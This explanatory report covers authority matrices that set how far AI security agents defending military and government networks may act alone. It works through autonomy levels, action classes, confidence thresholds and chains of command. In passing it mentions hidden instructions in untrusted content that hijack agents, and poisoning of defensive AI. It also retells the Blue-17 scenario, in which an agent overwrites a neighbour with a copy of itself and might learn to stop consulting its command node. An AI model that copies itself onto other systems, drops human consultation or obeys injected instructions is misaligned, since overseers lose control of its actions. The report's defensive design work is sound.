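# Authority matrices for automated action in defence and government security operations, and the legal limits on automated response

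## What an authority matrix is and who uses one

An authority matrix is a table that records, for each kind of action a piece of security software could take, whether the software may take it on its own, within what limits, and who is responsible for the result. The software is an agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, today usually built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A defensive action is any step to stop or contain an attack, such as blocking an internet address or cutting a computer off from the network. For example, one row might allow the agent to quarantine up to fifty suspicious emails an hour without asking, and make the head of email security responsible for its mistakes. Advance permission for a named action within stated limits is called a standing grant, and the person or post responsible for the result is the accountable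 official.

The people who defend military and government networks use authority matrices, and many of them already keep something similar for human staff. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asked organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. An authority matrix is largely such a list, with software replacing some of the people and with limits added. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has encouraged defence organisations to follow joint guidance with allied agencies that recommends introducing AI agents incrementally, with human oversight and explicit accountability, which a matrix can record.

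### From alert to response

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks and responds to them. It works from logs, the records that computers, firewalls and login systems keep of their activity. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers the logs and raises an alert when activity departs from a normal baseline. An analyst then investigates whether the alert reflects an attack or something harmless, such as someone working odd hours. If it looks like an attack, the team usually contains the intruder first and cleans up later.

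Alerts are often wrong. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), alert rules that are too lax miss real attacks, but the more common fault is rules so sensitive that analysts start to overlook real alerts among the false alarms. The platform also misses events when logs are incomplete. If only ten of an organisation's twelve directory servers send in their logs, it cannot detect events on the other two. An automatic response that starts from an alert is subject to the same errors and gaps, so it needs a confidence threshold, which is how sure the system must be that an attack is real before it may take a given action.

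### An intruder on a logistics network

The rest of this report uses an invented incident as its example. At 02:40 on a Sunday, the operations centre that defends an army's logistics network gets an alert about a workstation in a supply depot. Once a minute, the workstation sends a short encrypted message to a server abroad, which a commercial hosting company rents to a customer the army cannot identify. Malware often contacts its controller this way, but some ordinary software sends similar messages, and the supply clerk who uses the machine may have installed such a program without asking. The analysts suspect an intruder but have no proof. They have six possible responses.

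| Possible response | Where it would happen | What follows if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the server's address | Firewall at the edge of the network | Nobody on the network can reach anything else at that address |
| Isolate the workstation | Endpoint manager, the software that controls individual computers | The depot loses one machine and whatever work was in progress on it |
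| Disable the user's account | Directory of user accounts | The clerk cannot sign in anywhere |
| Shut down the login server | Server management console | New sign-ins fail across the logistics network |
| Read the user's mailbox | Mail server | Nothing stops working, but the clerk's correspondence is no longer private |
| Disable the foreign server | A computer the army neither owns nor runs | The hosting company and its customer lose a working machine |

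The firewall, the endpoint manager and the other tools in the middle column are enforcement points, which carry out an action or refuse it. The right-hand column roughly describes blast radius, or how much a mistaken action would disrupt. Reversibility is separate from blast radius and depends on whether someone can undo the action before its harm spreads. A technician can reconnect a workstation in a minute, but once someone has read a mailbox, that can't be undone. Disabling the foreign server is the only external response in the table, meaning an action on or against a computer outside the defender's networks without its owner's consent. The other five are internal defence, because they stay within networks that the army owns or has authority to defend.

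### Playbooks and agents

Automatic response is older than AI agents. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) runs playbooks, scripts that set in advance what to do when a particular event occurs. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as typical steps. For the depot workstation, a playbook might isolate any machine that contacts an address on a list of known malicious servers, then open a ticket for an analyst. The playbook would do nothing if the rented server were not on that list.

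Playbooks also fail. A badly configured platform can misclassify regular behaviour as an attack and isolate working systems, so the directorate considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. But because a playbook is written down, someone can read it before it runs, test it, and find the line that would have isolated the wrong machine.

An agent starts from a goal, such as "contain this intrusion", and works out the steps as it goes instead of following a preset sequence. It might look up the foreign server, search for other machines that have contacted it, and choose a response based on what it finds. Machines have done a narrow version of this for a decade. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs found and patched flaws in their own software, and attacked their rivals', without human help. Dotterrer, Hauptman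 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that those programs could handle only the file formats and types of flaw that the contest specified. Most purpose-built defensive agents since then have learned by trial and error on simulated networks. They quickly choose a containment step or adjust a firewall rule, but they do poorly on networks unlike the ones they trained on. Language models bring the general knowledge and reasoning about context that these agents lack.

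*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, an article on Army networks that predates the current language models, uses a battlefield scenario that shows how far an agent's own choices might go. A defensive agent called Blue-17 detects malware on the device it protects and requests instructions from its command node, but the enemy is jamming communications and no answer comes. It contacts two neighbouring agents and gets no reply from them either, so it acts alone and confines the malware to a decoy environment for observation. A late reply then arrives from one of the neighbours with an invalid signature. Blue-17 concludes that the neighbour is compromised, quarantines it, and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

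This is a story and not an experiment, but it exposes a difficulty. The article says that an agent with no human involvement must be highly confident before it acts, and that an alternative is for the agent to defer to a human analyst when its confidence is low or moderate. Yet Blue-17 chose the decoy because it was not confident, and it acted because nobody answered. The article also raises the possibility that such an agent could learn from experience that asking the command node is generally fruitless and stop asking, whereas a playbook cannot learn to do so.

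The official who grants the authority can approve a playbook line by line, but an agent's steps are not written in advance, so the official has to decide which kinds of action it may take. For example, the official might allow the agent to isolate workstations but not servers, regardless of how it reaches that step.

### Can, may, and lawfully may

Three sorts of permission stand behind any action on a network, and they are easy to confuse.

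An agent has technical permission for an action when its account has the necessary rights and the enforcement point will carry out its commands. It has delegated authority when a superior with the power to decide has said it may take the action. Legal authority is the statute, order or rule that makes the action lawful. An action needs all three, and having one is poor evidence of having the others.

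Suppose an administrator gave the agent a mail credential months ago so that it could remove phishing messages, and the credential also opens every mailbox in the depot. The agent can now read the clerk's correspondence, though nobody with the standing to approve that has done so. If the commander of the operations centre then approves it, the agent has delegated authority as well as technical access. The approval does not settle whether the law lets the army read this person's mail for this purpose, because a commander cannot delegate a power that the commander does not hold.

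An agent can also have permission to act but lack the technical means. The law may permit the army to isolate its own workstation, and the commander may have approved it in writing, but the agent cannot isolate the machine if nobody installed the endpoint manager's software on it.

Part of the trouble is that "authorised", in computing, generally means that a system checked a credential and found it valid. A log that records an action as authorised in that sense is evidence only of technical permission, but an investigator reading it a year later could easily take it as evidence of the other two kinds. Legal questions also come up sooner than many engineers might expect. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on automated responses within an organisation's own network lists lawyers or compliance experts among the staff the organisation may need when it configures them.

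### In the loop and on the loop

Delegated authority comes in degrees. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes an action and a person must approve it first. In the depot, the workstation would keep sending its messages until the duty analyst pressed a button to approve isolating it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. In the depot, the agent would isolate the machine and notify the analyst, perhaps with only enough time to undo the step. The approval gate is the point at which the person approves, stops or reverses the action.

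The idea of grading automation came from engineers working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. An operator on a ship cannot steer such a vehicle moment by moment over a slow acoustic link, so the vehicle's computer has to make some of the decisions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, set out ten levels of automation to describe how much the computer decides. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests an option, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves, then gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person. The familiar distinction between in and on the loop falls around the middle of the scale, where the computer goes from needing a person's approval to acting unless the person vetoes.

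In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that designers could set the level of automation separately for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. An operations centre might therefore collect and sort its logs with no human involvement, let software recommend a response, and require a person's approval to carry it out. An authority matrix also divides the last function by kind of action, so that isolating a workstation and shutting down a login server can have different autonomy levels. Current matrices generally use about five levels, compared with Sheridan and Verplank's ten.

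Levels can also change over time. MeriTalk, a US government technology news outlet, reported that Brian Hermann would like to automate 75 to 80 per cent of a defensive operator's daily work. Hermann runs cyber acquisition at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates much of the US military's network infrastructure. He considers automation that always needs a "man in the loop" inadequate against adversaries who use AI. He described a process in which people would first approve response rules written by an AI, and some rules would later take effect immediately. He also said that the Defense Department is not ready for independent AI decisions at scale, partly because it does not yet know how to accredit them and partly because an adversary might poison or hijack the system that makes them.

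### Why speed forces the question

Organisations use standing grants of authority mainly because analysts do not always have time to review an action before it is taken. The FBI made this case in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, writing that AI-enabled attacks move significantly faster than human ones. ("Super intelligence" here means AI; Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order directed the change of term.) The FBI wrote that core containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, "should be configured to execute automatically", with security staff reviewing the activity afterwards.

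The notice gives no figure for the speed. An FBI alert from November, reprinted in the Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that some intrusions using ARTEX, an open-source AI attack framework, went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That is slower than machine speed, and a well-staffed centre could respond in time on a weekday afternoon if the right alert reached the right analyst. At 02:40 on a Sunday, with a long queue, it may well not respond in time. CISA found that these frameworks use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations. By November 2026, it had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. Defenders are therefore probably as short of analysts' attention as they are of time.

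The FBI advised organisations to contain attacks automatically, but to investigate suspicious addresses before blocking them, because cloud providers reassign addresses and one that an attacker used last month may now belong to a harmless service. It also said that any internal AI tool that reads untrusted outside material must be unable to change system settings without human validation, because an attacker can hide instructions in that material. A defensive agent that reads the clerk's email, or files that the intruder left behind, looks very much like such a tool. Automatic containment is therefore easier to achieve with a fixed playbook than with an agent, and the notice does not resolve the conflict between automatic containment and human validation.

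Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been more doubtful about using agents in defence. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon argues that a failed attempt usually has no consequences for the attacker, while a defender works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Success is also harder to recognise in defence, so a person has to judge each action and be accountable for it. Dotterrer and colleagues see a similar imbalance, because one person can launch an automated attack with little infrastructure, while automated defence requires integration, validation and coordination across an organisation.

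Even so, the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks. For now, Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and judging any further automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those measures, switching off the depot's workstation is very different from switching off the login server behind it.

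## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

Chismon's criteria explain why switching off a workstation matters less than switching off a login server, but they don't cover how independently an agent should act in either case. Lenny Zeltser, who builds security programmes, published a fuller method, the Security Autonomy Matrix, in 2026 and summarised it for SANS, a security training organisation. The matrix has one row for each security workflow, such as isolating computers after a detection or removing phishing messages from mailboxes. Most of the work in completing a row is filling in one cell, which records how independently the agent may take each kind of action in that workflow. The other cells record the accountable official, the approval gate, the harm that remains possible, and the events and date that reopen the decision.

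### Five levels and five kinds of action

Zeltser adapted the levels from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | The depot workstation at 02:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does everything | The analyst finds the odd traffic in the logs and isolates the machine |
| Advisory | The agent recommends and a person acts | The agent recommends isolation and the analyst carries it out |
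| Supervised | The agent acts once a person has approved that action | The agent prepares the isolation and waits for the analyst to approve it |
| Conditional | The agent acts alone within set limits and a person handles exceptions | The agent isolates the machine, provided it has isolated fewer than five in this incident |
| Independent | The agent acts alone and a person audits it later | The agent isolates the machine and an analyst looks over the week's isolations on Monday |

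The step from supervised to conditional adds the most authority, because from the conditional level onward an action can take effect without individual approval. A standing grant also becomes necessary at that step.

Zeltser sorts actions into five classes so that each can have its own level. Reading means querying data such as logs or mailboxes, which changes nothing but may expose something private. Writing means changing the state of a system in a way the agent can reverse. Sending means communicating with anyone outside the team that runs the agent, and nobody can unsend a message. Spending means committing money or a resource such as cloud quota, and an agent can use up a budget before anyone checks. Deleting means removing something, or destroying state that can be recovered only from a backup or by rebuilding it. The depot's agent might read logs independently, isolate workstations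 conditionally and delete nothing without approval.

Some commands belong to more than one class. If the agent disables the clerk's account and emails the depot's manager about it in one step, that step is both a write and a send, and the lower of the two levels applies to all of it. A script belongs to every class whose effects it could have. If nobody can predict its effects, Zeltser's rule is to keep every class the script might touch at the supervised level and have a person inspect the code before each run. This applies to many of the scripts a language-model agent writes for itself.

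### What the agent can undo

The hardest line to draw is between writing and deleting. Zeltser's test is to list every change the action makes inside the system, then check whether the agent could reverse each one there with the authority it already has. The action is a write if the agent could reverse every change, and otherwise a delete. Restoring from a backup does not count as reversing a change, because someone had to save the copy beforehand.

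Isolating a computer from the network passes the reversibility test because the agent can reconnect it from the same endpoint management console. Disabling an account also passes. Killing a process, which means forcing a running program to stop, fails. The program can start again, but whatever it held in memory is lost, and if an intruder planted the program, that memory may be the only evidence of what it was doing. Killing a process therefore belongs to the stricter class, even though it is less disruptive than isolating the whole machine.

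Quarantining a file also counts as a delete, because the file can be restored only from a saved copy, and the endpoint product discards its copies after a set number of days. Granting someone a permission counts as a write because the agent can withdraw it, although withdrawing it does not undo anything the person did in the meantime. Shutting down the depot's login server counts as a delete because it clears the server's memory, even though a technician can switch the server on again.

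Zeltser classes an action as a delete even if a copy is saved, because otherwise any team could reclassify a dangerous action as a write by adding a backup, and the row would be wrong if the backup failed. A backup can still justify a higher level. The summary for SANS recommends routing an agent's phishing removals through a recoverable quarantine so that the agent can handle routine ones alone. The removals are still classed as deletes, but an official can raise their level because an administrator can restore a message removed by mistake.

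Class is only a starting point for choosing the level. Isolating the clerk's workstation and isolating the login server are both writes, and the agent could quickly reverse either, but isolating the server has a much larger blast radius. Reversibility also depends on when the agent acts. A ten-minute outage of the login server might go unnoticed at 03:00 on a Sunday, but on a Monday morning, with convoys waiting for loading orders, it could do damage that reconnecting the server would not repair.

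Reading carries risk even though a wrong query changes nothing, because email and other untrusted content can contain an attacker's hidden instructions. In workflows that involve such content, Zeltser would keep every costly or hard-to-reverse class of action at the supervised level or lower, or tighten the limits on what the agent can reach. The FBI calls for human validation in these cases and does not offer tighter limits as an alternative. The FBI's approach seems the safer default for a network where the attacker may be a foreign intelligence service.

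### Scores and lists

Five levels had already appeared in research on security operations centres. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, also borrowed from driving automation, but they calculate the level instead of leaving it to judgement. Their formula is

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Trust is itself a weighted sum of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. A score near 0 means manual work, 0.4 to 0.6 means that the AI acts with human approval, and 0.9 or more means full autonomy.

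In this formula, enough trust cancels any amount of risk. With both weights set to 0.5, blocking an address, with complexity 0.2, risk 0.3 and trust 0.8, scores 0.95. An action on the login server, with complexity 0.5, the maximum risk of 1 and an AI that has earned trust of 0.95, scores 0.96. The formula therefore puts an action that could halt the logistics network in the same band as a firewall block. An official could use it to start a discussion, but shouldn't use it to fill in a cell of the matrix.

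Mohsin and colleagues also assign one score to a whole task. In their example of the middle level, a platform starts isolating computers by itself when it detects malware but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts. Zeltser would record this as two grants, conditional for ordinary machines and supervised for the rest. A commander could not tell from a single score which machines the agent may isolate alone. Their ranking of tasks is more useful. Blocking an address already known to be malicious scores 0.8 to 1, sorting phishing emails with human review scores 0.4 to 0.7, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw scores 0.1 to 0.3.

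Rob Fuller developed his Standing Authority Matrix independently of Zeltser. It has no scale. It lists minor actions chosen because they are easy to reverse, and each entry names an approver and gives the steps for undoing the action. Listed actions run at machine speed, and all others wait for a person. This helps a duty analyst at night, who needs to know only whether an action is on the list. However, the list cannot distinguish between an agent that may prepare a server shutdown for approval and one that should only suggest it, so a centre that wants its agent to do more than the safe minimum will need the longer table.

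The idea is older than AI agents. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) recommended sorting responses by their benefit and by the regret that would follow a mistake. It recommended low-regret actions against unconfirmed threats as the best place to add automation. For example, an organisation could block a suspect address that no one there had ever tried to reach, and nobody would notice the block if the suspicion were wrong. It advised more investigation before any disruptive response to an unconfirmed threat. It also pointed out that many organisations insist on approving their own automated responses but let an antivirus vendor take the same actions without knowing how the vendor decides.

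These schemes sort actions mainly by how bad a mistake would be. They give much less guidance on how sure the agent must be before it acts, and the right response to an ambiguous alert like the depot's depends on that threshold.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose an alert arrives and a person could review it in an hour. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the cost of acting if it is not, and H the harm an attacker would do during that hour and the action would have prevented. If the agent acts at once, it pays F only when the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it waits, the organisation suffers H only when the attack is real, and the expected cost is pH. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pH, which rearranges to

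p > F / (F + H)

This is a standard result in the theory of decisions where some errors do more harm than others. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose far more by approving a fraudulent payment than by refusing a legitimate one. If missing an attack does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 10 per cent probability of attack.

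The next step is to find p. Suppose 1 in 1,000 events on a network is part of an attack, and the detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless events. Out of 10,000 events, 10 are attacks, and the detector flags 9.9 of them on average. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100. About 10 of the 110 alerts are real, so p is roughly 9 per cent, far lower than most people would guess.

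The mistake in the guess is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a small installation that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which touched ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, only about two in three of its alarms would be correct. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2 per cent would be. The false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the example above, a perfect detection rate would leave p at 9 per cent, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent.

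Real operations centres are not clearly better off. Mohsin and colleagues cite a survey in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them, and studies in which up to 99 per cent of alerts were false.

Two responses to the depot alert need different levels of confidence, as some invented figures for hours of lost work show. Waiting for a review lets a real intruder do 50 hours of harm. Wrongly isolating the workstation loses 2 hours, so the agent needs p above 2/52, or about 4 per cent. Wrongly shutting down the login server loses 400 hours, so the agent needs p above 400/450, or about 89 per cent. At 9 per cent, the alert justifies isolating the workstation but is far below the threshold for shutting down the server. A matrix with a single confidence threshold for every action would get one of these decisions wrong.

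H depends on how long the alert waits for review, and so on whether a reviewer is available. Palo Alto Networks, a vendor that sells automated containment, reported that in 2025 the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. An hour's delay would give an intruder that fast most of the time needed to steal data. If the centre is fully staffed on a weekday and a reviewer can look within ten minutes, H might be only 8. The threshold for the workstation would then rise to 20 per cent, and the same alert would go to the analyst first. A grant could therefore reasonably be conditional at night and supervised during the day.

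### A hundred innocent workstations

At 10,000 events a day, an agent that follows this rule isolates about 110 workstations a day, about 100 of them wrongly. Commanders would soon reject the rule because of these errors, even though the correct isolations prevent 495 hours of harm and the wrong ones lose 200 hours of work.

The commander would have a point, because the formula treats each alert on its own. The first isolation loses two hours of work because the clerk can borrow the next desk. Once the agent has isolated half the depot, the clerk has no working desk to borrow, and F for one more machine is well above 2. Nobody can write a separate F for each successive isolation, so the grant limits the number of isolations instead. Zeltser's sample row for isolation allows an agent with a clean record to isolate up to five workstations per incident on high-confidence detections. Isolating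 a server or a sixth workstation requires the incident response lead's approval.

At 110 alerts a day, the agent on the example network would use up a daily cap of five in a little over an hour. The detector is therefore too noisy for the authority granted, and the remedy is to reduce false alarms or require stronger evidence for isolation before considering a higher cap. With false alarms at 0.1 per cent, the agent would isolate about ten uncompromised machines a day.

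The formula compares only acting now with waiting for a person, and leaves out waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every signal is too costly when attackers are rare, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. A second alert with the same error rates, if it were independent of the first, would raise p from 9 to about 91 per cent. But repeated alerts from the depot workstation would not be independent. It contacts the foreign server once a minute, so the detector will probably flag it every minute. If the cause is a harmless program, every alert is wrong for the same reason, so twenty alerts are hardly better evidence than one. A suspicious login from the same machine would be much more informative.

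Some theory supports using a threshold even when the decision recurs. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis, models a defender who continuously monitors a system and can intervene at any time, while the harm grows with the number of servers the attacker controls. For a system with one server, which is much smaller than an army's logistics network, the thesis proves that a best response is to intervene once the defender's belief that there is an intrusion reaches a threshold.

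### When being right also costs something

So far the formula has included no harm from acting when the attack is real. This is reasonable for the workstation but not for every action, because the agent only isolated the workstation sooner than the analyst would have after the review.

*From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) calculates a threshold for automatic isolation from the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, a casino company that shut down its own systems in response and lost over $100 million. The paper puts the cost of early containment at $15 million and the expected loss from doing nothing at about $68 million, and divides the first by the second to get 21.9 per cent. F/(F + H) would give 18 per cent for the same figures. The paper's threshold is higher because it includes the cost of containment whether or not the attack is real. This suits the MGM case better,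 because a casino that cuts off its systems loses business either way.

Both formulas are special cases of a longer one, which the textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* sets out with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes. Let K be the extra cost of having acted at once when the attack turns out to be real, compared with leaving the decision to the reviewer. The agent should then act when

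p > F / (F + H − K)

and should never act first if K is as large as H. With K at zero this is the original rule. With K equal to F it is Hossain and Calboreanu's.

K changes the answer for two of the hard cases. Suppose wrongly killing a process loses 2 hours. If its memory holds nothing of interest, the threshold is 4 per cent, the same as for isolation. If the memory is the only record of how the intruder got in, and losing it would add 45 hours to the investigation, the threshold rises to 2/7, or 29 per cent, and the depot alert no longer reaches it. In the login server case, if the intruder controls only one workstation, an analyst who confirmed the attack would still leave the server running. K is then 400 and H is 50, so no degree of certainty justifies an automatic shutdown. The 89 per cent threshold holds only for an intrusion so serious that the analyst would also have shut the server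 down.

It is easy to assign costs to the wrong outcomes. Elkan found such an error in a widely used set of loan data, whose costs implied that the effect of refusing a loan on the bank's cash depended on whether the applicant would have repaid it. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, assigns a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to a miss and 0 to correct decisions, and gives the threshold as 1/5. The correct threshold for those costs is 1/6. A threshold of 1/5 would be right if acting cost 1 whether or not the action was warranted.

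### Guessed costs and unreliable scores

The costs are guesses, and changing them can change the decision. Hossain and Calboreanu took their $15 million containment cost from the ransom that another casino company, Caesars Entertainment, paid to its attackers. A ransom has little to do with the cost of disconnecting a network. They also appear to count the attacker's chance of success twice, once in the simulated loss and again in the threshold. In their worked example, a single good alert raises the probability of an attack from 2 to 37.9 per cent, which is enough to trigger isolation. In their sensitivity test, the threshold is 7.3 per cent if containment costs $5 million and 51.1 per cent if it costs $35 million, so at the higher cost the same alert would not trigger isolation.

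A sensible response is to put ranges into the formula and see whether the decision changes. If wrongly isolating the depot workstation loses 1 to 4 hours and waiting loses 25 to 100, the threshold is between 1 and 14 per cent. The alert's 9 per cent falls inside that range, so someone has to judge the case. Wrongly shutting down the login server might lose 200 to 800 hours. With the same range for waiting, the threshold is never below 67 per cent, so the answer is no anywhere in those ranges. The formula is probably most useful for finding actions like this, where the decision doesn't depend on precise estimates.

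The cost formula also depends on p, the probability that an alert is real. An agent's confidence score can be used as p only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 alerts scored at 95 per cent turn out to be real. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the formula is safe to use only if the scores are calibrated and the data represent the real setting. Elkan noted that one common type of classifier tends to give scores too close to 0 or 1, even though it usually ranks cases in the right order, and recommended finding the threshold by experiment.

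Scores also become inaccurate when a detector moves to a new network, because developers often train detectors on data with far more attacks than any real network has. Elkan proved how to correct a probability for a different base rate, assuming that attacks and harmless events each look the same in both places. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events reports a 99 per cent probability of attack for the depot workstation. On a network where 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, the corrected figure is 9 per cent. If an official had the raw score in mind when writing "the agent may shut down the login server above 89 per cent confidence" into the matrix, that entry would have authorised the shutdown. The row should therefore state how often alerts with a given score have proved right on this network, however the tools then apply the threshold.

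### Reviewers who err and attackers who interfere

The formula also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. Suppose that analysts wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten, and that each dismissed attack leads to 1,000 lost hours. Waiting then loses another 100 hours on average whenever the attack is real, so H rises from 50 to 150 and the threshold for the login server falls from 89 to 73 per cent. On this calculation, the case for letting the agent act first gets stronger as reviewers get worse. But someone still reviews the agent's action afterwards, and an analyst who would have dismissed the alert may just as easily reconnect an infected machine twenty minutes later, which would remove much of the benefit of acting first.

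The reviewers may well be tired of false alarms. Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how many false alarms people tolerate, only studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, and in the depot example ten out of eleven are false.

Finally, the arithmetic doesn't account for attackers who cause false alarms on purpose. Someone who learns that the depot's agent isolates a workstation at 4 per cent suspicion can make harmless workstations look suspicious enough to be isolated. Each isolation is reversible, but 200 of them at 2 hours each would cause as much disruption as shutting down the login server, which the matrix doesn't allow the agent to do alone.

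A cap prevents that, but an attacker can exploit it. An intruder could set off five alerts on unimportant machines to use up the agent's allowance, then move to a sixth machine, whose isolation now has to wait for a person. So someone should be told when the agent reaches its cap. In Zeltser's sample row, every isolation pages the on-call lead, which helps if the pages are rare enough for the lead to read them. Axelsson mentions the old burglars' wisdom that the time to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, because the guards are used to false alarms then.

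### The depot's six responses

The table below applies this to the alert at 02:40, with p at 9 per cent and H at 50 hours. It assumes that the harm from wrongly blocking the server's address is 1 hour, and that the harm from wrongly disabling the account is 10 hours because the clerk may use it on several systems. The percentages are no more reliable than these guesses.

Blocking the address is the least disruptive action, but a hosting company can put several customers behind one address. The limit in that row is based on the Johns Hopkins example of an address that nobody uses. The decision about the account is less clear-cut. Isolating the workstation already denies the intruder most of what the clerk's account offers there, and 9 per cent is too little to justify the wider disruption, so the duty analyst decides.

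Reading the mailbox hardly fits the formula. It would not stop an attack in progress, so very little is lost by waiting, and a mistake would harm the clerk's privacy, which can't sensibly be measured in hours. It would also expose the agent to whatever the intruder may have sent the clerk, and under the FBI's advice the agent would then need a person's approval to isolate anything. Acting on the foreign server fits none of the five classes. Zeltser defines writing as a change to something the agent already has authority over, and the army has no authority over this server to give the agent.

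The legality column assumes that the army owns the equipment in the first four rows. A "yes" in that column means that neither a low threshold nor a commander's signature is enough to fill in the row.

| Response | Class | Level | Certainty needed | Limit or approver | Legality still to be settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the server's address | Write | Conditional | 2% | Only if no other machine on the network has used the address in the past month; the block ends after a day | No |
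| Isolate the workstation | Write | Conditional | 4% | Up to five workstations per incident, with a page to the on-call lead each time | No |
| Disable the user's account | Write | Supervised | 17% | Duty analyst approves | No |
| Shut down the login server | Delete | Supervised | 89%, or never if the intruder holds only one workstation | Incident response lead approves | No |
| Read the user's mailbox | Read | No grant yet | Formula does not apply | None until the legal authority is clear | Yes |
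| Disable the foreign server | None | No grant | Formula does not apply | Outside the operations centre's power to approve | Yes |

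## Who grants the authority and how it changes in a conflict

In two rows of the depot's matrix, the approver is someone in the operations centre. The duty analyst approves action on the clerk's account, and the incident response lead approves action on the login server. Neither job carries authority over the network by itself. Someone above them holds that authority and has delegated part of it to them, and the agent can receive no more than the last person in the chain of delegation holds.

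### Three officials and one login server

In the US military, three officials have a stake in whether software may shut down the login server. The operational commander directs the defence of that part of the network and can order the server shut down. The authorizing official accepts the risk of running a system, including the risk of running an agent that controls the server. The mission owner is responsible for the work an outage would stop, in this case the movement of supplies.

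In September 2024, US Cyber Command, which leads the military's operations in cyberspace, issued an order separating the role of network commander from that of mission owner. According to JFHQ-DODIN's *A Unified Force Approach to Managing Risk to the DoDIN* (2025), the order puts every part of the Defense Department's network under an area commander or director. That person must have authority over both the network and the people defending it, and must be accountable for the risk to the mission. Mission owners, whom the order calls sector commanders, identify and rank the systems essential to their missions. Several areas support each sector, and the sector commander may have no authority over them.

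The officer responsible for moving supplies may therefore be unable to forbid a shutdown. The officer can influence the decision earlier, by getting the login server onto the list of essential systems before anyone writes the matrix. If nobody consulted the officer, the estimate of shutdown harm used for the server's row is probably wrong, even if the security team worked out the threshold carefully.

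Under the U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025), only an authorizing official can accept the security and privacy risk of operating a system. This official must be a general, a senior civilian executive or an equivalent, and also decides whether a significant change to a system requires a new authorisation. Letting an agent disable accounts when it could previously only read logs looks like such a change. Only government personnel may hold the post, so neither a contractor that runs the agent nor the company that sold it can accept the risk on the Army's behalf.

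One person can hold two of these roles. The commanding general of NETCOM, the command that runs the Army's networks, directs their defence and is also the authorizing official for the Army's whole portion of the military network. The power to direct comes through Cyber Command, while the Army's chief information officer appoints the general as authorizing official. A matrix should record which power the general is using with each signature, because a successor might hold only one.

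### How orders reach the depot

The military calls the power to direct the network's defence "directive authority for cyberspace operations". Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel created it in November 2014. Before that, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, each organisation set its own priorities and did what it could with its own resources. General Robert Kehler, who then headed Strategic Command, had concluded that this did not work. The holder of directive authority can issue binding orders to every part of the Defense Department's network. The authority is permanent and does not replace commanders' ordinary control of their forces. It covers only that network, so it gives nobody power over the foreign server in the depot incident.

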